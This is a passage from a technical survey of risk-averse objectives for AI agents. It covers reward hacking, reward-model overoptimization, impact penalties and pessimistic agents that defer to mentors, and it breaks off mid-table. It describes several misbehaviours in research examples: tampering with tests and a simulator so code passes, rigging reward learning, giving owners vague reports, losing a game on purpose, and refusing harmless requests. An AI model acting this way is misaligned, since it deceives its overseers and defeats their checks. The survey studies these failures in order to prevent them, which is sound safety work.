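Let plans 1 and 2 have feature totals φ₁ and φ₂, and let d = φ₁ − φ₂ be the difference. Measured against reference features c, the score of plan 1 is

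J₁ = mean(w·(φ₁ − c)) − α · SD(w·(φ₁ − c))

and J₂ is the same with φ₂. The two scores differ by

J₁ − J₂ = mean(w·d) − α · [SD(w·(φ₁ − c)) − SD(w·(φ₂ − c))]

The difference in means doesn't depend on c, but the bracket does. By the triangle inequality, the bracket lies between −SD(w·d) and +SD(w·d), and it reaches these limits when c equals φ₁ or φ₂. So if the gap in means is larger than α · SD(w·d), the plan with the higher mean scores higher for any reference point c. If the gap is smaller, whichever plan the designer chooses as the reference scores higher.

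At the fork, take the robot that gives u a 90 percent chance of being 0 and a 10 percent chance of being −10. The short route is better than the long one by 2 + u, which has a mean of 1 and an SD of 3. With α = 1, the two reference points lead to opposite choices:

| Reference | Short route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | 1 − 3 = −2 | 0 | long |
| Short route | 0 | −1 − 3 = −4 | short |

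In the second row, the robot treats staying off the unfamiliar terrain as riskier than crossing it. When α is below 1/3, it takes the short route in both cases.

A well-chosen reference can also make the penalty more effective. Bajgar and colleagues note that demonstrations look equally likely if the values of all actions rise or fall together, so watching an expert can't reveal the overall level of reward. Suppose uncertainty about that level has an SD of 30 and affects all plans equally, while independent uncertainty about one plan's side effect has an SD of 4. The side effect then raises that plan's total SD only from 30 to about 30.3, so it barely changes the penalty. A large amount of chance would mask it in the same way. Comparing each plan with a reference that shares the uncertain level removes the 30 and leaves the full 4.

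Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points. The first gives the initial state a value of zero under every hypothesis, so the robot stays where it is when it is very unsure. The second sets zero at the average feature totals from training, so the robot falls back on behaviour like what the designer approved. The third compares each trajectory with all others under the same hypothesis, which roughly corrects for how much reward is available.

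The training feature totals worked best. The researchers attribute this to the training and test maps being so similar that the robot could usually find a route like those it had taken in training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. For example, a robot that moves from gardens to a warehouse might find no plan with close to its usual amounts of grass and dirt.

### Language-model agents and rare hazards

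*TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies a related penalty to language-model agents that carry out tasks with software tools. Every request in its benchmark, SafeTask, is harmless, but a hidden condition sometimes makes the quickest way to fulfill the request destructive. The benchmark contains 1,295 tasks from 64 business domains, and a hazard is present in 12.4 percent of episodes on average.

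In one task, a user asks the agent to retire three old database tables. The agent can delete them all with a single call, but in 10 percent of episodes the tables hold 1,126 prices that exist nowhere else. The agent can run a check to find out whether they do. It earns 1 for finishing the job, and loses 0.05 for each call and another 0.20 for the check. If it destroys the data, its reward is −0.70.

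Deleting without a check takes two calls, including one to close the ticket. It earns 0.90 nine times in ten and −0.70 otherwise, for a mean of 0.74 and an SD of 0.48. If one check is enough, with two repairs when necessary, the careful plan earns 0.65 without repairs and 0.55 with them, for a mean of 0.64 and an SD of 0.03. A risk-neutral agent skips the check, but an agent that follows the mean-minus-SD rule runs the check once α exceeds about 0.22.

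Dong and colleagues kept only tasks where the shortcut has a higher mean return but much worse bad outcomes, so SafeTask can't be used to estimate how common such conflicts are. The harm is not strictly a side effect, because the reward already includes it. The agent is uncertain about the state of the database, not about what the user wants. The experiment tests whether a penalty on bad outcomes changes behaviour once the reward reflects the danger, but not how the reward comes to reflect it.

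The researchers compared untrained models with models trained by either group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard method that maximises mean reward, or their own method, Tail-Aware Post-training (TAP). In the table, harm is the percentage of hazardous episodes in which the agent caused damage, and completion is the percentage of hazard-free episodes in which it finished the job.

| Model | Harm: untrained | GRPO | TAP | Completion: untrained | GRPO | TAP |
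|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6 | 99.7 | 66.5 | 96.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8 | 99.3 | 81.6 | 88.2 | 98.9 | 94.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9 | 99.0 | 56.9 | 95.9 | 99.5 | 94.8 |

Training on the mean reward almost eliminated checking. TAP reduced harm below the untrained level for all three models, while completion fell modestly, but every agent still caused damage in more than half of the hazardous episodes. For OLMo-3-7B, telling the untrained model to be careful resulted in a harm rate of 80.0 percent, slightly lower than with TAP. Most of these figures come from a single training run.

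Making the reward for harm more negative had little effect under GRPO. Even when negative rewards were multiplied by eight, harm stayed between 94 and 96 percent for all three models. In the database task, the change would work on an agent that actually maximised the mean, because lowering the reward for harm from −0.70 to −2.80 would reduce the shortcut's mean to 0.53, below the careful plan's 0.64.

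Raising an already very large penalty for disasters has little effect because GRPO standardises rewards. For each request the model makes 32 attempts, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt ends in disaster and the penalty is very large, that attempt's standardised reward approaches −√31, or about −5.6. Increasing the penalty further raises the standard deviation by almost the same proportion, so that standardised reward hardly changes. Attempts that ran the check still rank below those that skipped it and avoided disaster. In groups without a disaster, the size of the penalty has no effect.

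TAP standardises the rewards too, but then gives each attempt a weight proportional to exp(βz), where z is its standardised reward and β is −2. The lowest rewards receive by far the largest weights. An attempt's credit is 1 minus 32 times its share of the total weight, and training makes attempts with positive credit more likely. Suppose that in the database task 30 attempts skip the check without harm, one runs the check, and one destroys the data:

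| Attempt | Reward | Credit under GRPO | Credit under TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped the check, no harm | 0.90 | +0.21 | +1.00 |
| Ran the check | 0.65 | −0.69 | +1.00 |
| Destroyed the data | −0.70 | −5.50 | −31 |

GRPO discourages the careful attempt, while TAP encourages it as much as it encourages the lucky ones, because the return lost by checking is negligible compared with the loss from a disaster.

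This advantage disappears when a group contains no disaster. A lone careful attempt then has the lowest reward, and TAP gives it a credit of −31. If hazards occur 8 percent of the time and the other 31 attempts all skip the check, about 7.5 percent of groups contain no disaster, which is enough to make the average credit for checking negative. This may partly explain why so much harm remained on SafeTask. On a second benchmark, CAPE-Bench, the researchers trained with hazards in 40 percent of attempts, so nearly every group contained one, and reweighted the results to match a rate of 10 percent. TAP reduced Qwen3-8B's harm on CAPE-Bench from 31.2 percent to zero, while GRPO raised it to 86.3 percent. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the lack of disasters in some groups is only a possible explanation.

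TAP's objective is the entropic risk of the standardised rewards, and a short calculation connects it to the mean-minus-SD rule. For normally distributed rewards with mean μ and SD σ, entropic risk with coefficient θ is μ − (θ/2)σ². Standardising the rewards first has the same effect as using θ = |β|/σ on the original rewards. In the original units, the objective is then

μ − (|β| / 2σ) · σ² = μ − (|β|/2) · σ

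This is the mean-minus-SD rule with α = |β|/2, so TAP's setting of β = −2 corresponds to α = 1. This equivalence comes from a calculation, and Dong and colleagues did not test it.

It also describes the value of the objective more accurately than it describes the training. Each update treats the group's SD as fixed, so θ stays at |β|/σ while the policy changes. The gradient of μ − (θ/2)σ² is then ∇μ − θσ∇σ = ∇μ − |β|∇σ, so each update pushes the policy as if α were 2. SafeTask's rewards are also far from normal. If every attempt at the database task takes the shortcut, the exact penalty is about 1.85 SDs instead of 1, because entropic risk gives extra weight to a rare disaster.

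Standardising matters because the spread of rewards within a group shrinks as training makes the attempts more alike. With a fixed coefficient on raw rewards, risk aversion would therefore fade. In runs without standardising, harm rose to 71.9 percent for Qwen3-8B, 90.8 percent for OLMo-3-7B and 99.6 percent for Gemma-3-4B.

TAP can also greatly reduce the average return. In a simple test with US investment returns since 1927, GRPO learned to choose the stock market, which returned an average of 12.2 percent a year, while TAP learned to choose one-month Treasury bills, which returned 3.3 percent. Treasury bills score higher under the mean-minus-SD rule for any α above about 0.53.

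### Penalising the impact itself

If an agent is certain of a wrong reward, a penalty on its uncertainty about the reward does nothing. A penalty on the agent's effects on the world still works, because it doesn't require a posterior over rewards.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise changes in what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, starts with a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most that the agent could earn under auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

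R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Breaking a vase changes how well the agent can do under every reward that involves vases, so it incurs a penalty even if the true reward isn't among the auxiliary rewards. In five gridworlds, the full version of the method always achieved the best outcome. An ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner, where nobody could get it out, and bumped into a person. In the crate task, a simpler version of the method needed only five random auxiliary rewards to avoid getting the crate stuck.

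The impact penalty measures the average size of the changes in an agent's prospects across rewards, whereas the SD measures how much those changes differ. Suppose an action raises the agent's prospects by 5 under one reward and lowers them by 5 under another. The average absolute change and the SD are both 5. If the action raises them by 5 under both rewards, the average absolute change is still 5, but the SD is 0. An impact penalty therefore penalizes even a change that is good under every hypothesis, while the mean-minus-SD rule penalizes only changes whose value is uncertain. But the mean-minus-SD rule can deter an agent from harm that leaves its future options intact, such as running a noisy machine at night, if its hypotheses assign different values to noise.

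Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, compares how easily the agent can reach each state s from its current state x and from a baseline state b. If R(x; s) is the reachability of s from x, the penalty is proportional to

average over s of max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

A reachability penalty grows with the number of states that the agent has put out of reach, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized more than breaking one. A designer still has to balance the penalty against the task reward, because too large a penalty would stop an agent from breaking the eggs it needs to make an omelette.

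Impact penalties also have a reference-point problem. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that it didn't cause. In a gridworld with a sushi conveyor belt, Krakovna and colleagues found that such an agent took the dish off the belt before a customer could eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo the good it has done. In another of their gridworlds, it rescued a vase from the end of a belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break.

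Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment solves both problems, but can miss delayed damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that has to open a door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent takes the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so the comparison gives it no reason to go back and close the door. They recommend comparing the outcome with what would have happened under a default policy followed from the start, which does give the agent a reason to close the door. They also reward the agent for keeping future tasks achievable, but count only tasks that would also have been achievable under the default policy, so that the agent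 has no reason to prevent changes it didn't cause, such as a person eating food. They leave the choice of default policy to the designer, which can be difficult because doing nothing is sometimes dangerous, as it would be for a car on a winding road.

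## Reward hacking: when the penalty prevents it and when it encourages it

Side effects happen because the proxy reward leaves something out, and an agent may or may not come across them, whereas its own search tends to find reward hacks. A planner that compares many plans and keeps the one with the highest estimated return is, in effect, also searching for the plans whose returns it most overestimates.

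### Why search favours overestimates

Suppose an agent estimates the returns of 100 unfamiliar plans that are all really worth 3 points. Its errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and an SD of 2. The highest estimate will be about 8, because the largest of 100 such errors is typically about 2.5 SDs. With a million plans, the largest error is typically about 4.9 SDs, so the plan with the highest estimate looks as if it were worth nearly 13 points, though it is still worth 3. Decision theorists call this overestimation the optimizer's curse.

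Now add 100 familiar plans that are worth 5 points each, which the agent estimates with an error SD of only 0.5.

| Best-looking plan | True value | Estimate | SD | Score at α = 1 | Score at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5 | 6.25 | 0.5 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Unfamiliar | 3 | 8.0 | 2 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

A risk-neutral agent picks an unfamiliar plan and loses 2 points as a result. The penalty prevents this mistake once α exceeds about 1.2. With a million plans of each kind, α has to be about 3.5, so a value that works when the agent compares a few plans can be too low when it compares many.

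An ideal Bayesian agent wouldn't need this correction. Its prior would value unfamiliar plans at about 3, and it would shrink its estimates toward that value. Its mean for the plan it selected would then be right on average, however many plans it had compared. Neural networks' estimates are rarely shrunk enough, so in practice the SD penalty partly makes up for the error in the mean.

The correction worked here because the overestimated plans were also the uncertain ones. Suppose instead that a hack is actually worth 0, but the agent estimates its return at 8 with an SD of 0.2, while an honest plan has a mean of 6 and an SD of 1. The hack then scores higher than the honest plan by 2 at α = 0 and by 2.8 at α = 1. The penalty can remove a hack only if the agent is less certain of the hack than of the honest alternative. The Lavaland agent was less certain of the hack because its two sensors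 gave conflicting readings of the lava. The boat-racing agent had no such uncertainty about the points it collected in its lagoon.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study how bad the results can be when an agent knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed proxy reward that depends only on outcomes. They assume that random behaviour is fairly harmless (an untrained robot falls over), that skilled pursuit of an arbitrary goal is disastrous, and that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. To keep the expected true reward above a safety threshold, the designer must then supply at least D/p bits of information about the true reward. D measures how far the threshold lies above the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal, and p is the best chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent has of bringing about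 any one particular outcome. If the threshold is 0.5 and the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is also one in a million, the designer needs about 4 million bits.

Real rewards are not independent across outcomes, and a second theorem covers an agent that generalises within groups of similar outcomes. Generalising lowers the requirement only if a whole group is much easier to reach than any single outcome in it.

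This result still applies after subtracting the SD if every plan leads to a known outcome. If the agent's beliefs give outcome o a mean reward of m(o) and an SD of s(o), then m(o) − α · s(o) is also a fixed reward for outcomes. The penalty may make better use of the information the designer has supplied, but it doesn't add any. Marklund and colleagues consider limiting optimisation more promising. They prove that an agent that stays close enough to harmless behaviour can improve on that behaviour even when its proxy contains very little information.

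### Ensembles of reward models

The same problem arises when developers train language models on human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Eventually the responses get worse even though their scores keep rising, which researchers call overoptimization.

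Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether five reward models would be harder to exploit than one. They combined the five scores using the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus λ times the variance. Each episode ends after one response, so the response's reward is the whole return and they didn't have to add up uncertainty over time.

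The made-up scores below show the effects the different combinations can have. The honest response has a true value of 3, and the hacks have true values of 2 or less.

| Response | Scores from five models | Mean | SD | Lowest | Mean minus SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Hack that fools one model | 12, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Hack that fools four | 12, 12, 12, 12, 2 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
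| Hack that fools all five | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Ranking responses by their mean score puts every hack above the honest response. Ranking by the lowest score rejects a hack as long as at least one model scores it low. The mean-minus-SD rule rejects the hack that inflates one model's score when α exceeds 0.25, but rejects the hack that inflates four scores only when α exceeds 1.75. No α helps against a hack that inflates all five. At α = 2, the rule never scores a response above the lowest of its five estimates, and for K models the corresponding α is √(K − 1).

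Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human annotators. It labelled pairs of responses, and they trained much smaller proxy models, with between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on those labels. The five members of an ensemble trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25 percent of the labels, because human annotators disagree roughly that often.

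The first experiments used best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and returns the one with the highest score, with n up to 12,500. With flipped labels, taking the mean of the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization, but taking the lowest score or penalizing variance did not. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved final quality, as judged by the large model, by about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with flipped ones.

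Overoptimization was harder to eliminate in reinforcement learning. Using the lowest score or the variance penalty reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for straying from the original language model. With a single reward model, that second penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance. This is good evidence that penalising disagreement helps with errors that differ between reward models. But the labels were flipped at random, so they didn't teach the models the kind of consistent mistakes that people often make.

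Ensembles also require a lot of computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes the same variance penalty and explores a way to estimate uncertainty that requires less computation and that a developer can add to an existing reward model.

### Errors that all the models share

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Some remains because disagreement measures only the part of the error that varies between models. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part with an SD of 2 and an individual part with an SD of 1. Five models then disagree by about 1 point, while the error of their mean has an SD of 2.05. With 100 models, the disagreement is still about 1 and the SD of the error is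 still about 2, because adding models averages away only the individual errors.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, found that ensemble disagreement can miss unfamiliar inputs altogether. Five reward models trained on ordinary preference data disagreed about as much on familiar chat as on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese. The researchers' alternative is a single model that outputs both a mean and an SD for each response. If two responses have means μ₁ and μ₂ and SDs σ₁ and σ₂, the model's probability that a person prefers the first is

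E[1 / (1 + exp(−z))], where z is normal with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂²

Training on people's choices shrinks the model's standard deviations when it orders a pair correctly and widens them when it orders the pair incorrectly, so the standard deviations need no separate labels.

Their method penalizes overlap between reward distributions instead of the SD, because an SD means little until one compares it with the gaps between the means. For each response, they compute how much its reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtract 10 times the average overlap. They then trained a small language model against each kind of reward and measured how often a judge preferred its responses to those of GPT-4o.

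| Reward | Training steps until the peak | Highest win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 640 | 49.1 |
| Ensemble, mean | 896 | 47.0 |
| Ensemble, lowest | 896 | 50.3 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance penalty | 896 | 47.8 |
| Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model | 960 | 54.7 |

The ensembles delayed the decline by 40 percent but hardly changed the best result. Language models trained on the single reward model learned to refuse harmless requests. This hack presumably earned high rewards because the reward model's training data contained many justified refusals. Language models trained with the new method answered normally.

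Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the SD directly, which worked less well than subtracting the overlap. This is weak evidence against a well-tuned SD penalty, because the overlap has no units and the SD is in units of reward, so the same weight can have different effects on the two. The weight on the overlap penalty also mattered. At zero, the method did about as well as a single reward model, and at 50, the language model failed to learn a stable strategy.

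The overlap measure also has a weakness, which is that a hack whose estimated reward is far above that of every other response gets a small penalty because it overlaps so little with them. For two responses with equal SDs, the overlap is exp(−d²/8), where d is the gap between their means in SDs. It falls from 1 when the means are equal to 0.14 when they are four SDs apart.

In another experiment, they reversed a growing share of the training labels. The model's uncertainty rose until half the labels were wrong, then fell as its confidence in the reversed preference grew. This was correct behaviour for their purposes, since mostly consistent labels leave little uncertainty. But a well-calibrated reward model will therefore be certain of any mistake that most annotators share, such as judging dry tomatoes to be watered because they look it, and no such method can detect those mistakes.

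Later methods have therefore also changed what the reward model learns. The Robust Reward Model, which Sun and colleagues used for comparison, adds training pairs that help separate how well an answer responds to the question from features that people like regardless of the question. In their test, it peaked after 576 steps with a win rate of 49.2 percent, so it did no better than the ordinary model.

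### Discounting doubtful rewards

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, from April 2026, combines disagreement among models with disagreement among the people who supply the reward. The agent keeps five estimates of each action's value, with mean μ and SD σₘ. Three simulated annotators rate the reward, and their ratings have an SD of σₕ. The agent picks the action with the highest

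μ / (1 + λ(aσₘ + bσₕ))

With the settings in the experiments, the denominator is simply 1 + σₘ + σₕ.

Dividing the mean by 1 + σₘ + σₕ makes the penalty grow with the mean. If σₘ + σₕ is 1, an action with a mean of 8 loses 4 points and one with a mean of 80 loses 40, whereas the mean-minus-SD rule would subtract the same amount from both. When the mean is negative, uncertainty raises the score. An action worth −8 for certain scores −8, but one with the same mean and a total SD of 3 scores −2, so an agent with only bad options favors the more uncertain ones. The paper's proof that uncertainty lowers the score assumes a positive mean. The ranking of actions also depends on the units of reward. If the designer multiplies all rewards by a large number, the 1 in the denominator becomes negligible and the agent ranks actions by the ratio of mean to SD, much like the Sharpe ratio.

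The main test is a set of gridworlds with a goal worth 10 points and traps that give the agent 4 points each time it enters but lower its true reward. The paper compares the method with nine baselines across its grid and robot tasks, including standard, conservative and ensemble algorithms. On a 10 × 10 grid with three traps, a standard agent entered traps 4,289.5 times in its last 100 episodes, and three cautious or constrained algorithms did no better. An agent using the new method entered them 274 times, 93.6 percent fewer than the standard agent.

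The test made the traps easier to recognise than real hacks would be. The third annotator's ratings had a noise SD of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 everywhere else, so the annotators tended to disagree most at the traps. Their disagreement doesn't fully explain the result, because on a smaller grid the discount cut trap visits from 16.2 to 4 using only the value estimates, and to about 0 with the annotators added. It is less clear why the value estimates should help. All five were learned from the same deceptive reward, so where they differed, it was about how much proxy reward an action would bring, not about whether the proxy was right.

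An agent can also avoid traps by doing very little. Walking straight to the goal on the large grid would earn about 8.2 points, but the new method averaged 1.23 while still collecting some reward from traps, so it probably seldom reached the goal. The figures for the smaller grid conflict. The agent's visible return there was 9.1, about the reward for reaching the goal, but its true return was −4.0, exactly the total penalty for taking 40 steps without reaching the goal.

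In a simulated walking task, the standard agents reached returns of about 350, while the new method stayed near 110. The paper treats 110 as the return expected from a proper gait, based on a separate policy trained with a penalty on jerky movement. A low return alone doesn't show that the robot walked well.

The method explicitly assumes that the expected size of Δ, the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward for an action, is at most f(σₘ, σₕ), where f increases with both kinds of uncertainty. Where the agent is nearly certain, the proxy must therefore be nearly right, so the assumption excludes hacks that fool every model and every annotator. The paper warns that an ensemble can reach "spurious agreement" on a deceptive reward and adds annotators for that reason, but annotators can also agree on a mistake.

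### Making the reward certain

A hack can look certain by accident, as when every model shares an error. An agent can also make its reward certain through reward tampering, which is interference with the process that produces or reports the reward. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of power cuts and on whether its code passes simulated tests. Most cuts are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. The test result is now certain because the code passes regardless of its quality.

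Whether the mean-minus-SD rule encourages this depends on what G stands for. Suppose G is the reward that the agent's reward channel will report. Honest work has a mean of 8 and an SD of 5, because the agent can't be sure how well it will go. A tampered signal pays 6 for certain. A risk-neutral agent does the honest work, because 8 is more than 6. Under the rule, the honest work scores 8 − 5α, so the agent tampers once α exceeds 0.4. Here the designer's safety measure has created the motive. (If tampering could pay 20, the agent would tamper at every α, and the penalty would make no difference.)

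The risk of failure makes tampering less attractive. If the agent has a 10 percent chance of being caught and getting a return of −10, tampering has a mean of 4.4 and an SD of 4.8. It is then almost as uncertain as honest work and much worse on average, so the agent won't choose it unless α exceeds 18. This risk protects the designer only until the agent becomes good at tampering. If the chance of failure is one in a thousand, the switching point falls back to about 0.45.

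As with other repeated choices, a longer task helps prevent hacking only if the uncertainty about honest work comes from luck that varies independently from day to day. Over 100 such days, the alpha at which the agent switches to hacking rises from 0.4 to 4. It stays at 0.4 if the agent is unsure what the reward channel responds to, because that uncertainty is shared across all the days.

Now let G be the true reward, about which the agent is uncertain. Tampering with the meter achieves nothing the designer wants, so its true return is 0 under every hypothesis, however high the reading. Honest work scores higher than tampering for any α below 1.6. Above that, the agent prefers doing nothing to working, but it has no reason to tamper, because tampering scores no better than doing nothing and scores worse if it might do damage. A designer who uses the penalty should therefore apply it to the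 agent's beliefs about the true reward, as inverse reward design does, and not to its forecast of the reward channel's readings.

### Steering what it will later believe

Those beliefs have to come from evidence, and an agent that learns its reward while acting can influence the evidence. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse what can go wrong. They describe a learning process by the probability P(R | h) that it gives to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if

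P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over possible environments μ. The right reward is then a fact about the environment, and the agent's actions can only help to reveal it. A weaker condition is that the process is unriggable, which means that the expected final reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows.

The running example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and takes the answer as settling the matter. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If both parents are sure to give the same answer, the child learns a fact by asking either one, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

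In a gridworld version, a robot loses 0.1 reward per step and can walk to a pile of money or a stethoscope, with the option of visiting either parent first. In one experiment, both parents would say "doctor" and the robot could predict this, but the learning process treated the two possible answers as equally likely until the robot asked. The robot therefore avoided both parents and took the money, for a nominal value of 4.9. Under the reward its parents would have named, it received −0.1, while going straight to the stethoscope would have given it 0.9.

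The mean-minus-SD rule would have helped here. Taking the money without asking returns 9.9 or −0.1 with equal probability, so it has a mean of 4.9 and an SD of 5. Asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope returns 0.7 for certain. The robot asks once α exceeds 0.84, because the penalty for the uncertainty of not asking then outweighs the higher mean.

In other cases the penalty adds a new reason to manipulate. Suppose a robot finishes a job and can give its owner a clear or a vague report. The owner is equally likely to value the job at 10 or 0 after a clear report, but always values it at 5 after a vague one. The expected reward function is the same either way, so the owner's process for setting the reward is unriggable, and a risk-neutral robot has no preference. Under the mean-minus-SD rule, the clear report scores 5 − 5α and the vague one scores 5, so the robot prefers the vague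 report for every positive α.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process leads to the same optimal behaviour as some uninfluenceable one. Their proof compares expected rewards, so it doesn't cover an agent that also penalises spread. Such an agent needs an uninfluenceable process. The job's worth would then be a fact that a vague report leaves unknown, and both reports would score 5 − 5α. There are reasons to use an uninfluenceable process with risk-neutral agents too. In another example from the paper, a coin decides which side an agent will play at chess, and the agent can arrange beforehand to be rewarded for its opponent's win. The process is unriggable because the coin is fair, but the agent still makes this arrangement, since losing on purpose is easier than winning.

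Armstrong and colleagues propose to make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened under some fixed default policy. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. If the instruction instead refers to the reward that person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, forging the note doesn't increase its reward. In the gridworld, agents that learned this way went straight to the right object when they already knew the answer. However, the designer has to specify the counterfactual precisely in advance. Armstrong and colleagues think that any process people can modify as it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

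### Pessimism about novel schemes

The tampering example assumed that the agent was certain which signal counted as its reward. An agent with more open-minded beliefs would be uncertain, and Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter based a design on this uncertainty. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020) explains the design with two hypotheses about a computer in Oxford. The first is that reward depends on how satisfied the human operators are, and the second is that it depends on which keys somebody presses on a certain keyboard. Everything the agent has seen fits both. An agent that believes the second would seize the keyboard if it could, but if the first is true, seizing it would make the operators unhappy and earn the agent very little reward.

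Their agent assigns a probability to each of a countable set of world-models. It selects the most probable ones until their total probability reaches β, then values each policy by its lowest expected return under any of them. Suppose honest work returns 8 under both hypotheses, while seizing the keyboard returns 10 under the keyboard hypothesis and 0 under the operators' hypothesis. If the agent gives the operators' hypothesis a probability of 5 percent, it does the honest work for any β above 0.95. An agent following the mean-minus-SD rule would need an α above 0.69 to do the same. If the probability is 0.1 percent, β must be above 0.999 and α above 6.3.

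The agent can also defer to a human mentor, and tends to when the mentor's expected return looks higher than its own pessimistic value. If the true environment is among its world-models, the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would, and the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero. For any class of events of limited computational complexity, the designer can also choose β so that, with probability as close to 1 as they like, the agent never takes an action that immediately causes such an event for the first time. The designer has to bound how complex the disaster is to recognise, but doesn't have to define it.

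michaelcohen concedes that the agent is intractable and might never greatly exceed its mentor at a safe level of β. Rohin Shah, in a comment on the post, doubts that a method that ignores what people value can be both safe enough to exclude every catastrophe and useful enough to compete with other AI systems.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) reaches similar guarantees with a simpler agent. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new scheme and much to lose. It maximises the ordinary mean, so all its caution comes from the prior. If a scheme has probability p of leading to −L for ever, its value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 1,000, this bound falls to −1 when p is about 0.2 percent. A mentor takes over whenever the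 best value the agent can find is −1 or lower. Mentors also take over at random for short periods, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, so the agent can learn from them.

An SD penalty on top of this prior would make the agent far more cautious. A one-in-a-million chance of −1,000 lowers the mean by only 0.001 but gives the return an SD of about 1. At α = 1, the penalty would cancel the entire value of a plan that otherwise achieves the maximum return.

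Ebtekar and Cohen prove two guarantees:

- Capability: if the agent's prior gives the true environment some positive probability, and real rewards are never negative, the agent does about as well as its best mentor or better on all but a vanishing share of steps. The number of exceptions in the first T steps grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), for any positive ε. Mentors whom the agent almost never samples don't count.
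- Safety: let E be an event that a program of K bits can recognise from the history. If the prior covers all computable environments and L is at least 2^(K + C), for a constant C that doesn't depend on E, the agent's own planner never takes an action that triggers E before a mentor has done so.

The safety proof works because the prior includes a world that behaves normally until E happens and gives a reward of −L from then on. Until E happens, no evidence can count against that world, and the simpler E is, the higher that world's prior probability. Including this world protects against shared errors, which an ensemble can't do. Five reward models may all rate circling in a lagoon as excellent, but if the mentors have only ever raced, the first full circle is a simple, unprecedented event, and a large enough L rules it out. The protection depends on the mentors' behavior, since an agent whose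 mentors circle may circle too.

Strengthening one of the two guarantees weakens the other. The bound on the agent's total squared shortfall against its mentors includes the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). The total can't exceed T, so with L = 1,000 the bound is uninformative until T reaches about 2 × 10²⁰ steps. Protecting against events that take one more bit to describe doubles L, which multiplies that number of steps by about 64. The agent may do well much sooner than the bound guarantees, but nobody can test this by running the agent, because the universal prior isn't computable. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate it.

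The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad, so it avoids beneficial actions that no mentor would take, including any that need more skill than the mentors have. It might build a successor without its constraints. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

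## How behaviour changes as alpha rises

An agent usually has more to choose from than one hack and one honest plan. Suppose it has five options, with these predicted returns:

- a hack that might turn out to be worthless (mean 14, SD 12)
- a shortcut with a possible side effect (mean 11, SD 6)
- a familiar detour (mean 7, SD 1)
- a harmful act whose reward the agent wrongly thinks it knows (mean 5, SD 0)
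- doing nothing (mean 0, SD 0)

Under the mean-minus-SD rule, the plans score as follows:

| α | Hack | Shortcut | Detour | Harmful act | Nothing | Choice |
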